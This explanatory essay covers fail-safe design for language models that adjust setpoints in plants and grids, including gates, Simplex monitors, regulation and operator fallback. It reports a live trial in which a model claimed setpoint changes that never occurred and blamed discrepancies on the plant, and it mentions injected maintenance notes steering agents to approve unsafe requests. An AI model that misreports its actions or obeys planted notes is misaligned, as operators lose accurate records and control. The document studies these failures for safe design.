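# Fail-safe design for language models that operate physical infrastructure, and the cost of caution

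## How a language model comes to operate equipment, and what can go wrong

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that, when a part fails, the machine ends up in a condition that harms nobody. A gas boiler shuts its gas valve if the flame goes out, and a train stops if its brake line loses air pressure. Engineers now have to work out what fail-safe design means for a new kind of component, the large language model, which is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer a written request with more text or with a command to other software. Since about 2023, researchers have been connecting these models to heating systems, chemical plants and power grids. Most of these systems are simulated, but a few are real, and in those the text a model generates can change a temperature or a flow.

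The model will sometimes be wrong, unsure or silent, so the plant needs a fallback for each case. The fallback is usually cautious: reject the command, keep the old settings, call a person, or shut down. But a system that rejects too many good changes wastes energy and loses production, and on a power grid it may leave a line overloaded when a timely change would have relieved it.

### The layers of a control system

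Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment operational technology, to distinguish them from office IT. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the standard arrangement in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The lowest level is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as room temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, makes the correction. A household thermostat and its boiler form one such loop.

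A supervisory controller sits above the local loops, collecting readings from the local controllers and sending them new setpoints. In one of NIST's examples, a control centre polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. At the top level, operators use screens to watch the process and change setpoints. Supervisory and local loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

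Many hazardous plants also have a safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves, which acts when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls cannot disable it. *OperAItor* (2026), an open-source simulated chemical plant for testing language models, has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. The language model works above them as a supervisor that deals with faults.

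That is where most designs put it. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey work on language models in control systems and describe the model as a slow supervisor over a fast controller. The reason is partly speed: a model needs seconds to minutes, and a fast loop has to act within milliseconds. In a simplified form of their notation, the local controller computes its command *u* from the state of the plant *x* and some parameters θ:

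u(t) = κ(x(t), θ)

The function κ is the ordinary control law, and it runs all the time. The language model supplies only θ, which may be a setpoint, a limit or an operating mode. θ stays fixed until the model's next answer arrives.

This separation also helps to contain errors. Write the model's choice as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the best choice and δ is the error. If the control law does not react too sharply to θ (Lipschitz continuity with constant L), the error shifts the command by at most L times the size of δ, and a loop that can tolerate disturbances of that size stays within bounds. Du and Chan offer this as a template for designers, not a theorem. It assumes that δ has a bound, which nothing inside a language model guarantees, but a range check outside the model can supply one. For example, if software accepts only humidity setpoints between 3% and 7%, and the best value lies in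 that range, no accepted answer can be more than four percentage points off, though whether an error that large is harmless depends on the plant.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to fault recovery. The ordinary control loops stay unchanged. The model proposes a new operating mode or new setpoints, and software outside the model checks each proposal and returns rejected ones with the reason. If a fixed number of attempts fail, control passes to a fallback that engineers prepared beforehand. The plant's existing safety system stays in place, which fits official advice against using language models for safety decisions.

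Practice lags well behind these designs. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published up to March 2026. Four reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. The main exception was a test in a real office, where a model chose setpoints during two periods totaling about seven and a half weeks. The experimenters reported energy savings of 47.9% in the condition that relied on the model alone, a large saving, but from a single office. The review also found that the control prototypes lacked a formal layer of constraints between the model's output and the equipment.

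### A live plant in Korea

A plant in Daejeon, South Korea, does have such a layer. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints on a low-humidity air-handling system at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The system supplies a test chamber with the kind of very dry air that industrial dry rooms need. A desiccant rotor, a turning wheel of moisture-absorbing material, dries the air to a frost point near −40 °C. An air-handling unit with a chilled-water coil, electric heaters and a humidifier then conditions it. The equipment is commercial, and several research groups use the plant daily.

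A programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the local control loops, drives the machines. Operators change setpoints through supervisory software or a web page. A server beside the plant logs all measurements about every 15 seconds and hosts the language-model assistant.

The model has a single way to write to the plant. Every command goes through what Joo and Kim call an invariant safety layer, which is the same code in every run. In the usual vocabulary this is a gate: a check outside the model that approves or rejects each proposed action before it reaches equipment. It makes four checks in a fixed order:

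1. Is this setpoint on the list that the run allows?
2. Does the value lie within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's own guard on automated changes? The guard sets absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time between changes.

If the command passes all four checks, the layer writes the value, reads it back and records the command. It also records refusals. The checks limit what the model can do to the equipment. They need little computation and are easy to understand, but none of them predicts how a change will affect the air in the chamber.

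In each live run, Joo and Kim let the model change one setpoint. They told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to find out from the refusals. In one task, the model had to use a humidity setpoint to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other, it had to use the supply-air setpoint to raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, and a rise of 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. Every ten minutes, a program prompted the model to continue. A run ended when the model declared that it had finished, time ran out, the layer refused five commands in a row, or a plant safety rule stopped the run. The program then restored the baseline setpoint. Most of the evidence comes from GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also ran the dew-point task.

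Over 14 runs, the layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The refused commands were not all dangerous. Eleven tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, and the plant's written guidance is to adjust that setpoint together with the supply-air setpoint. The model was following reasonable engineering advice, but the experimenters had set different limits.

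The controlled variable reached its band in 12 of the 14 runs. The dew point reached its band in all eight runs, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. The temperature did so in four of six, after about an hour. The other two temperature runs started with the chamber still warm from daytime experiments, and Joo and Kim do not think those runs show whether the band was reachable.

The cumulative limit also prevented the model from making the full 0.6 °C change that the task required. It allowed 3 °C of change in the supply-air setpoint, which changes the chamber temperature by only about 0.5 °C, enough to enter the band. In one temperature run the model kept requesting changes after it had used up the limit, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

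The models controlled the plant better than they described it. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the evidence available at that turn. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. In at least four of the 14 runs, the responses reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In the worst case, a temperature run, the model issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, while its responses reported five setpoint changes, four of them with read-back values. Twice the model detected that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

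An operator reading only those responses would have thought the model was busy. The safety layer's log had no matching entries, and Joo and Kim conclude that this log, not the model's account, should be the record of what happened. They also tried putting the current readings in each prompt and asking again whenever the model answered without calling the plant's software. The share of unsupported claims was then 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs, although the runs with the extra prompting were shorter.

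Fourteen runs on one plant is a small sample, and the plant tolerates brief errors. The chamber responds with a time constant of about three hours, so a poor setpoint that stands for ten minutes barely changes the temperature. The runs are good evidence that a simple gate can contain a model on slow equipment, but much weaker evidence that it can do so on equipment that responds within minutes.

### Six failures to plan for

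A false report misleads the people who are supposed to step in, even though it does not move any equipment. A design that accounts for the model's failure has to cover five other problems.

The hardest failure to deal with is probably an action that looks plausible but is wrong. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, point out that a language model can write a fluent schedule for a power grid that breaks the limits of a line or a generator. The wrong numbers are presented as confidently as right ones, so an operator cannot tell them apart without rerunning the calculation. Vyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in a process plant, where a temperature setpoint can pass a range check even though the plant cannot reach it because its cooling is already at full capacity. Rojas and colleagues want software to report a number only if a trusted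 solver produced it and it passed a check, and otherwise to return a plain failure message.

A model can also give different answers to the same input, because generating text usually involves a random draw. Du and Chan therefore treat the model's output as a sample from a distribution. Neubauer and colleagues cite an energy-optimisation system whose recommendations varied from run to run, so a single successful test is weak evidence. Vyas and colleagues warn that a supplier may also change a cloud-hosted model without notice. They recommend logging the exact model version with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update.

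The model may also follow instructions hidden in the data it reads. To be useful, it has to read manuals, work orders and operators' notes, but it does not reliably separate information from commands, so anyone who can edit a maintenance note may be able to steer it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that an injected note led language-model agents to approve unsafe requests in tests on a simulated distribution grid. Few of the building systems that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed had any guard against such instructions.

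A model's answer can be wrong by the time it arrives, because it describes the plant as it was when the model started working. Du and Chan treat the wait as a delay in the feedback loop, a problem that control engineers know well. The acceptable delay depends on the process. Vyas and colleagues think batch processes and slow supervisory tasks can tolerate tens of seconds per decision. Neubauer and colleagues put the limit for some ventilation loops at seconds or less, but the systems they reviewed took seconds to minutes per cycle.

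Finally, the model may return no answer. The network can go down, the supplier can cap the number of requests, or the model can stop without producing a result. When Joo and Kim tested models on recorded data, a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, returned no answer in 13 of 27 trials in which it had to look up facts about the plant through query tools. Du and Chan treat a timeout like a lost message, so the controller keeps the last value it received. This is convenient, but the equipment then responds to a dead connection in the same way as to a deliberate decision to change nothing.

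Better models should give fewer wrong answers. Many of the studies in the review by Neubauer and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind current models, so the reported error rates are probably out of date. Outages and network delays have little to do with how capable the model is.

### Safe states, fallbacks and two kinds of error

Engineers call a step in which nothing is changed a no-op. The model can choose a no-op, or one can result when the gate refuses a command or the model fails to answer. The plant then keeps running on its old setpoints, which is usually fine for an hour in a test chamber but may be the worst response if a pump has just failed.

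So a no-op is not necessarily safe. A safe state is a condition in which the plant can stay without causing harm. A fail-safe design moves the plant into such a state after a failure, usually by stopping it, as the boiler does with its gas valve. A fail-operational design keeps the service going after a failure, perhaps at a reduced level. For example, an airliner that loses an engine has to keep flying on the other one. NIST similarly notes that systems whose failure would have large effects often need redundant controls or the ability to run in a degraded state.

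Keeping the service going requires a fallback controller, which is a simpler, proven controller that takes over when the model's action is missing or the gate has rejected it. The Korean plant had a modest version of this. Its logic controller kept running the local loops whatever the model did, and restoring the baseline setpoint returned the plant to familiar settings.

Xia measures two kinds of gate error separately. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unsafe actions that the gate lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks.

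A bank's fraud check on card payments works the same way. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent. The check stops nine of the 10, so its unsafe approval rate is 10%. It also blocks 50 of the 990 genuine payments, for a false rejection rate of about 5%. Even though both rates seem acceptable, 50 of the 59 blocked payments are genuine, because genuine payments are so much more common. For the same reason, a gate on a well-run plant may refuse mostly actions that would have done no harm.

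The bank could block fewer genuine payments by loosening the check, but that would usually let more fraud through. To reduce both errors, it needs better information, such as whether the customer has booked a flight.

We can't calculate either rate from the Korean log. It records that the layer refused 25 of 61 commands, but not what those commands would have done to the plant. The rejections of the eleven requests to change the chilled water may all have been false. Measuring the two rates requires knowing the outcome of every action, including what the blocked ones would have done, which is far easier in a simulator than on working equipment.

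## The case for keeping the model an adviser

If nobody can easily measure a gate's error rates on working equipment, one answer is to build a plant that does not need the gate. The model reads the plant's data and suggests changes. A person decides which changes to make, and either that person or the existing automation carries them out. The model has no connection that can move a valve or a switch.

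The main argument for keeping the model an adviser is that its failures are easier to contain. A wrong suggestion still has to get past somebody who knows the plant. A hidden instruction in a maintenance note can corrupt the model's advice, but the model cannot open a circuit breaker. If the supplier's servers go down, the operators lose a source of advice and the plant runs as it did before. Most contingency plans are rarely used, so their flaws can go unnoticed for years. On this view, the surest fallback is to run the plant without depending on the model, which staff already practise on every shift.

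Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US have built *GridMind*, an adviser of this kind for power grids. A grid operator asks questions in plain language, and language models coordinate several software agents to answer them. One agent works out generation schedules. Another uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find where equipment could fail. All the numbers come from established power-system tools, and the software verifies them before the operator sees them. Argonne reports consistently correct results with several language models, although these results come from standard test grids, not a working control room.

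### What the cyber agencies advise

The adviser role has official backing in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, including the FBI and the British, Canadian and German cyber-security centres.

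The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. They also warn that a model can invent a plausible falsehood and an operator may act on it.

"Safety" here covers only physical harm to people and property, so tripping an overheating reactor is a safety decision and choosing between two comfortable office temperatures is not. The agencies are less strict about control in general, advising owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because a model may respond too slowly. When AI acts directly on a process, a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies recommend adding points where a person steps in, such as when a reading crosses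 a safety threshold.

The agencies also describe where language models usually run. Engineers often sort a company's networks into levels, from 0 for sensors and actuators to 5 for business systems. Predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, close to the process, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agencies encourage designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing access back in, so that the AI does not become a permanent route for attackers.

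Much of the agencies' remaining advice is about failure. Every process that uses AI should have a way to return to traditional automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, such as a minimum quality for the AI's output. The AI should fail without disrupting critical operations, and the plant's emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace it. The agencies want buyers to ask first whether an established technology already does the job. Buyers should also ask whether the product can run on site without constant internet access, and settle in advance when the operator can switch off its AI features.

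The guidance gives engineers little detail, with no figures for the thresholds or for how fast a person has to take over. It is voluntary and does not override existing requirements. It is also a year old, and the argument that models are unreliable weakens as they improve. The argument from responsibility holds up better. The agencies say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use, and it is hard to hold a person responsible for decisions that nobody reviewed.

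### What the law and the safety standards require

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties only on systems that count as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the overseer must have a stop button, or something like it, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". That phrase refers to the AI system, which can halt cleanly and still leave a valve in the wrong position, so the duty does not cover everything an engineer would want from a safe stop.

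*Article 15*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act allows systems to meet this requirement through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but it does not require a backup.

Whether grid control counts as high-risk depends on what a safety component is, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the definition. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that handles only non-safety matters, such as performance optimisation or automation, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm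 DLA Piper suggests that AI for optimising a factory's energy use may fall outside the definition if a failure only wastes energy, but that AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown would probably qualify.

A grid assistant might or might not count as a safety component. If it suggests cheaper generation schedules to an operator, it looks like optimisation. If it switches lines by itself, a mistake could black out a hospital, which is a good reason to think it counts. The preamble to the original Act supports the opposite reading, because it describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and a grid does need whatever dispatches its generators. The duties do not apply yet, so no regulator has had to settle the question.

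Lawmakers have also postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month, the rules for listed uses, including electricity supply, start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the omnibus removed machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the separate machinery law.

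Functional-safety standards are older and stricter. The main international standard, IEC 61508, assigns each safety function one of four integrity levels. For a rarely needed function, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands, level 2 one in 100, level 3 one in 1,000 and level 4 one in 10,000. The 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at level 2 and above. *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, is more open to AI. It classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety methods apply to them, but it sets no requirements.

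A little arithmetic shows how demanding these levels are. Suppose a system has a true failure rate *p* and faces *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes them all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that *p*, the probability of failure, is below 1 in 100, a tester needs about 300 tests without a single failure. For 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000. A language model could work through that many simulated emergencies, but the simulations would have to resemble real ones, and the tests would have to be repeated after an update from the supplier. The standard also calls for evidence about how engineers designed the software, which is hard to supply for a model that learned its behaviour from text. CISA warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current AI standards are mostly written for office IT.

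This is a strong reason to keep language models out of emergency shutdown systems, but a weaker reason to keep them from changing ordinary setpoints, which usually carry no integrity level because a separate safety system backs them up.

### What researchers have let models do

Researchers who work on buildings have mostly kept to the adviser role. Neubauer and colleagues sorted the 66 studies in their review by who is responsible for the final action, using four levels:

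1. The model recommends, and a person decides and acts.
2. The model produces something, such as code or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before use.
3. The model issues commands without approval where little is at stake, as with comfort setpoints.
4. The model issues commands without approval where safety is at stake, as with an emergency boiler shutdown.

No study put a model at level 4, and only four put one at level 3. The reviewers judged none of the 66 studies ready for industry now, rating three as near-term and 63 as research only.

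These numbers reflect what researchers chose to try. The review includes no case of a model failing while in control of safety-critical equipment. The definition of "ready now" also excluded autonomous control of safety-critical actions. One person coded all the studies. The review left out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so it may have missed both the most advanced systems and some failed ones.

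One of the reviewed experiments gives a more direct reason for caution. Further training on examples of faults in air-handling units raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a standard test from 29.5% to nearly 100%. But other types of equipment needed separate training, and the model could name the right fault and still get the cause wrong, which may lead an operator to fix the wrong part. GPT-3.5 is a very old model by now, but wrong explanations are worth checking for in any successor.

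For any near-term use, Neubauer and colleagues want safety limits outside the model, a person to review any safety-related output, and a fallback controller or manual override that works when the model is unavailable. They also want logs and a test on real building data. Where a model works alongside a conventional optimiser, it explains the optimiser's choices and proposes slow adjustments, but must never override it. In one such system, each call to the model cost between 1.3 and 3.2 US cents.

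Keeping the model an adviser is easier to justify if giving it control would add little benefit. In one simulation calibrated to a real plant, a language-model controller beat an expert baseline by only 1.9%. The 47.9% saving in the office trial suggests that the benefit could sometimes be much larger.

Du and Chan instead rank the possible roles by what a control engineer can still prove once the model is part of the system. The more tightly the model connects to the fast control loop, the less the engineer can prove.

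| What the model does | What engineers can still guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writes control code offline | The strongest guarantees, because engineers verify the code before it reaches the plant | LLM4PLC, which writes code for industrial controllers |
| Tunes a certified controller while it runs | The controller keeps its guarantees, and designers can limit the model's influence | Adjusting a self-driving car's motion controller |
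| Breaks a goal into skills that a robot already has | The lower-level controller keeps its guarantees | SayCan, a robot planner |
| Outputs robot movements directly | Very little | RT-2, a model that turns images and text into movements |
| Acts as the plant's controller | Nothing | GPT-4o controlling the climate of a greenhouse |

The survey's ranking supports the adviser view only in part. A model that works offline and never touches the running plant gets the strongest guarantees, which favors keeping it an adviser. But the survey finds the best trade-off between performance and safety one step down, where the model changes a controller's parameters while the plant runs. Software filters check each change, and no person has to approve it. The ranking is therefore a good argument for keeping the model out of the fast loop, but has little bearing on whether a person should approve every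 slow change. It is also based on what can be proved about each design, not on accident records. Du and Chan call the general lack of formal stability proofs, including for systems in which the model only supervises, the field's central open problem.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the action a model recommends separately from its diagnosis. For example, a model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow meter. The benchmark's software checks whether the recommendation is complete, rests on valid evidence, addresses the hazard, stays within the model's authority and has acceptable consequences. Failing any one of these checks disqualifies the recommendation. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" all count as proper actions, and in one distillation-column case the model must escalate to pass. Misra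 and colleagues have written profiles for two plants but have not yet reported scores for any model.

### The person as the fallback

The adviser design assumes that a person will catch the model's mistakes and can run the plant without it. There is a simple condition for this to work:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the plant reaches a limit

The left side is not necessarily small, even when the staff are experienced. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working at 14:14, and the operators did not realise this for more than an hour. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major transmission lines went out of service. Shortly after 16:00 the failures spread, and about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power. The US-Canadian task force concluded in its final report (2004) that cutting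 about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout. The operators had most of an hour after the first line failed, which would probably have been enough if they had known about it.

The alarm software controlled no equipment. Like an adviser, it only informed people, yet the grid depended on it. This weakens the claim that an adviser's failure leaves the plant as it was before. The claim is true on the day of installation, but may not be after operators have spent a year learning to wait for the model's warnings. A separate signal that shows whether the adviser is still running would reveal a model that has stopped, but not one that runs normally and misses something.

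Too many warnings can be as bad as none. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. CISA warns that AI can also raise false alarms, which distract operators, lead to further errors and cause unnecessary downtime. The agencies therefore want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

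Relying on AI can also erode operators' skills, a risk the agencies name but give no figures for. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In a study of four Polish clinics published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and the result may not apply to control rooms. But the drop followed the introduction of a system that only advised doctors, who still did the whole procedure by hand.

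Operators may also come to approve suggestions out of habit. Suppose a model makes 40 suggestions per shift and one in 200 is wrong. On average, the operator sees a bad suggestion once every five shifts, after approving about 199 good ones. A better model makes fewer bad suggestions, but their rarity strengthens the habit of approving. If the operator has no time or tools to rerun the calculation behind a suggestion, requiring a signature delays the action and adds very little safety.

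Requiring an operator's signature may also lead to the wrong party being blamed. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The system gives no warning and leaves no record of what went wrong. They argue that responsibility has to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology. An operator who approves hundreds of suggestions that nobody could realistically check is in a similar position to the driver.

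These cases show that people can fail as a fallback, but none involves a language model in a control room, so they can't be used to estimate how often operators would fail there. Misra and colleagues accept that their benchmark cannot measure this, and they think alarm fatigue, over-trust in automation and loss of situational awareness all need studies with real operators.

### Training and staged authority

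The usual reply is that plants can manage these problems through good practice. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against something independent, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. It also recommends written procedures and keeping up manual skills. Human oversight itself probably does less to keep people trained than the agencies think, because approving a change takes different skills from working out what the change should be. A more convincing approach would be for staff to run the plant with the adviser switched off for some shifts, though the plant would lose whatever the advice would have saved.

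Authority can also grow in stages. Misra and colleagues define three settings. In the lowest, the model may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but not issue direct instructions to change the plant. In the middle setting, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. In the highest, it may propose actions from a fixed list within a fixed operating range, and the safety checks still apply. The model can lose authority during an incident, for instance when sensors become unreliable, but its claim to need more authority is not grounds for granting it.

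A plant could start at the lowest setting and compare the model's suggestions with what its operators did before moving to a higher one. Neubauer and colleagues would have designers specify in advance when the system bypasses the model, what the fallback controller does, and which safety tests the model must pass before it gains more autonomy. This is a sensible way to build evidence, but if the model's authority shrinks in an emergency, people have to take work back when the sensors are least reliable and the alarms are most frequent.

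Training can help people decide faster, but they still have to act within the time the plant allows. In a building that warms up over several hours, a trained operator can check each suggestion against the instruments, and the delay does almost no harm. For events that unfold in seconds, conventional protection acts before either the model or the operator could. The adviser design is least convincing for events between these extremes. An operator with ten minutes to relieve an overloaded line may not be able to verify a complicated switching plan, and then has to choose between trusting the model and ignoring it.

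## The case for an independent gate and a proven fallback controller

Software can check a complicated switching plan far faster than an operator can, which is the main argument for putting the safeguard in software outside the model. With a gate and a fallback controller, nobody has to approve each change. The plant stays safe even if the model is wrong or an attacker has misled it, as long as the gate and the controller both work.

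Engineers used this arrangement long before language models existed. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, now recommend it for large AI models in physical systems generally. They argue that these models should help with perception and planning but not control equipment directly, and that a running system should include a monitor and a verified safe controller. Their paper is a research agenda, so evidence for the arrangement has to come from other work.

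### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*). One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary controller based on the older 747's.

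A Simplex system has three parts. The untrusted controller runs the plant most of the time and can be any software, including software that nobody knows how to verify. The proven controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse mathematically, though it may be slower or less efficient. The monitor decides which of the two drives the equipment. In each cycle:

1. The monitor reads the state of the plant.
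2. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts where that command would take the plant by the next cycle.
4. If the proven controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the monitor passes the command on. If not, the proven controller takes over.

Sha's monitor lets a doubtful command through whenever the plant would remain recoverable afterwards, so it never has to check whether the command is a good one. Some software output is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a list is in alphabetical order without knowing how the program sorted it. Control commands are harder to check because the right command depends on what happens next.

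*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback controller can take over in that state and keep the plant safe from then on. The recoverable region is the set of all such states. It excludes states where nothing has gone wrong yet but the fallback controller could no longer keep the plant safe.

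### The latest moment to switch

Suppose a language model controls the flow of water into a tank that overflows at 10 m. The level can rise by at most 0.1 m a minute, and a monitor reads it once a minute. The fallback controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes 5 minutes. A careful engineer will assume that water enters at the full rate until the valve has shut.

In those 5 minutes the level can rise by 0.5 m, so the recoverable region ends at 9.5 m. The monitor has to act a little earlier, because the level can rise another 0.1 m before the next reading:

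switching level = 10 − 0.1 × (5 + 1) = 9.4 m

Below 9.4 m, the monitor can accept any inflow setting, however foolish.

A gate that checked only whether the tank would overflow before the next reading would not be enough. At 9.8 m it would approve full inflow, because the level a minute later would be 9.9 m. At 9.9 m it would reject the next command and start closing the valve, but while the valve closed, enough water could enter to raise the level to 10.4 m. The tank would overflow even though every approved command had led to a permitted level.

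If the sensor can also read 0.2 m too low, the monitor has to switch at 9.2 m. If the engineers are unsure about the maximum inflow and double the assumed rise to 0.2 m a minute, the switching level becomes 10 − 0.2 × 6 − 0.2 = 8.6 m.

| What the engineers assume | Control switches at | Capacity given up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sensor, rise of up to 0.1 m a minute | 9.4 m | 0.6 m |
| Sensor error of up to 0.2 m, same rise | 9.2 m | 0.8 m |
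| Sensor error of up to 0.2 m, rise of up to 0.2 m a minute | 8.6 m | 1.4 m |

Each assumption is reasonable, but together they prevent the model from using the top 14% of the tank. If the level rises by only 0.02 m a minute on an ordinary day, control will switch to the fallback controller 70 minutes before the tank could overflow.

Better equipment recovers some of this capacity. With a valve that closes in 2 minutes, the last figure in the table rises from 8.6 m to 9.2 m. Better prediction also helps. If the inflow depends only on the valve setting, a monitor with an exact sensor could approve the model's request for a setting that raises the level by 0.02 m a minute at levels up to 9.88 m. It would still reject full inflow above 9.4 m.

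### How later versions avoid needless switching

Damare and colleagues base their switching rule on the particular command in this way. They applied it to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels' inverter, and a standard controller served as the fallback. The rule uses a barrier certificate, a function *h* of the plant's state that is positive only where the fallback controller can provably keep the voltage within its limits. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor estimates the value that *h* would have one time step after the proposed command *u*. It then subtracts λ, the largest possible error in that estimate, and switches if

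ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

It also switches if any measurement is close enough to an operating limit to cross it within one step.

Damare and colleagues tested how early the rule acts by replacing the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, about three time steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage reached the limit of 0.4944. With the real neural network, the monitor never had to step in during 100 test runs, so the guarantee had almost no effect on performance in normal operation. With only the solar panels connected, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback controller.

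Such a thin margin requires a very accurate model of the plant. The equations Damare and colleagues used gave voltages within about 0.2% of the detailed simulator's. Equations for a chemical plant or a regional grid will probably be less accurate, and larger errors mean a larger λ and earlier switching.

Handing control back needs a rule of its own, because a system that returns control as soon as the danger has passed may switch back and forth every few seconds. Damare and colleagues return control only when

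h(x) ≥ m × η × |ḣ(x)|

where η is the time step, ḣ is the rate at which *h* is changing, and *m* is a number of steps that the designer chooses. In the tank, *h* could be the distance below 9.5 m. If the level is falling by 0.05 m a minute and *m* is 10, the model gets control back at 9.0 m. A poor choice of *m* does not make the plant unsafe, since the monitor can always switch again, but it can wear out equipment or leave the slower controller in charge for longer than necessary.

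Rapid switching can also destabilise a system even when each controller is stable by itself. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025) therefore set a dwell time, a minimum period that the proven controller stays active. Their system steers a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path.

Letting the model try again can also avoid a needless switch. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) extends the design for self-driving cars. When an action fails the check, the monitor tells the driving software which limits it broke. The software then computes a new action, which the monitor overrides only if it fails too. In a simulation where the software had missed an obstacle in its lane, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. Without the retry, in a different simulator, the car braked to a halt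 in all 10 runs. The simulators used different driving software, so the retry may not account for the whole difference.

A language model can take minutes to correct a rejected command. If the tank's monitor allowed it 2 more minutes to do so while the old setting stayed in force, the switching level would fall from 9.4 m to 9.2 m. The extra time may be worth the lower switching level on a slow process, but on a fast one the fallback controller should take over at once, and the model can work on a better proposal while it runs.

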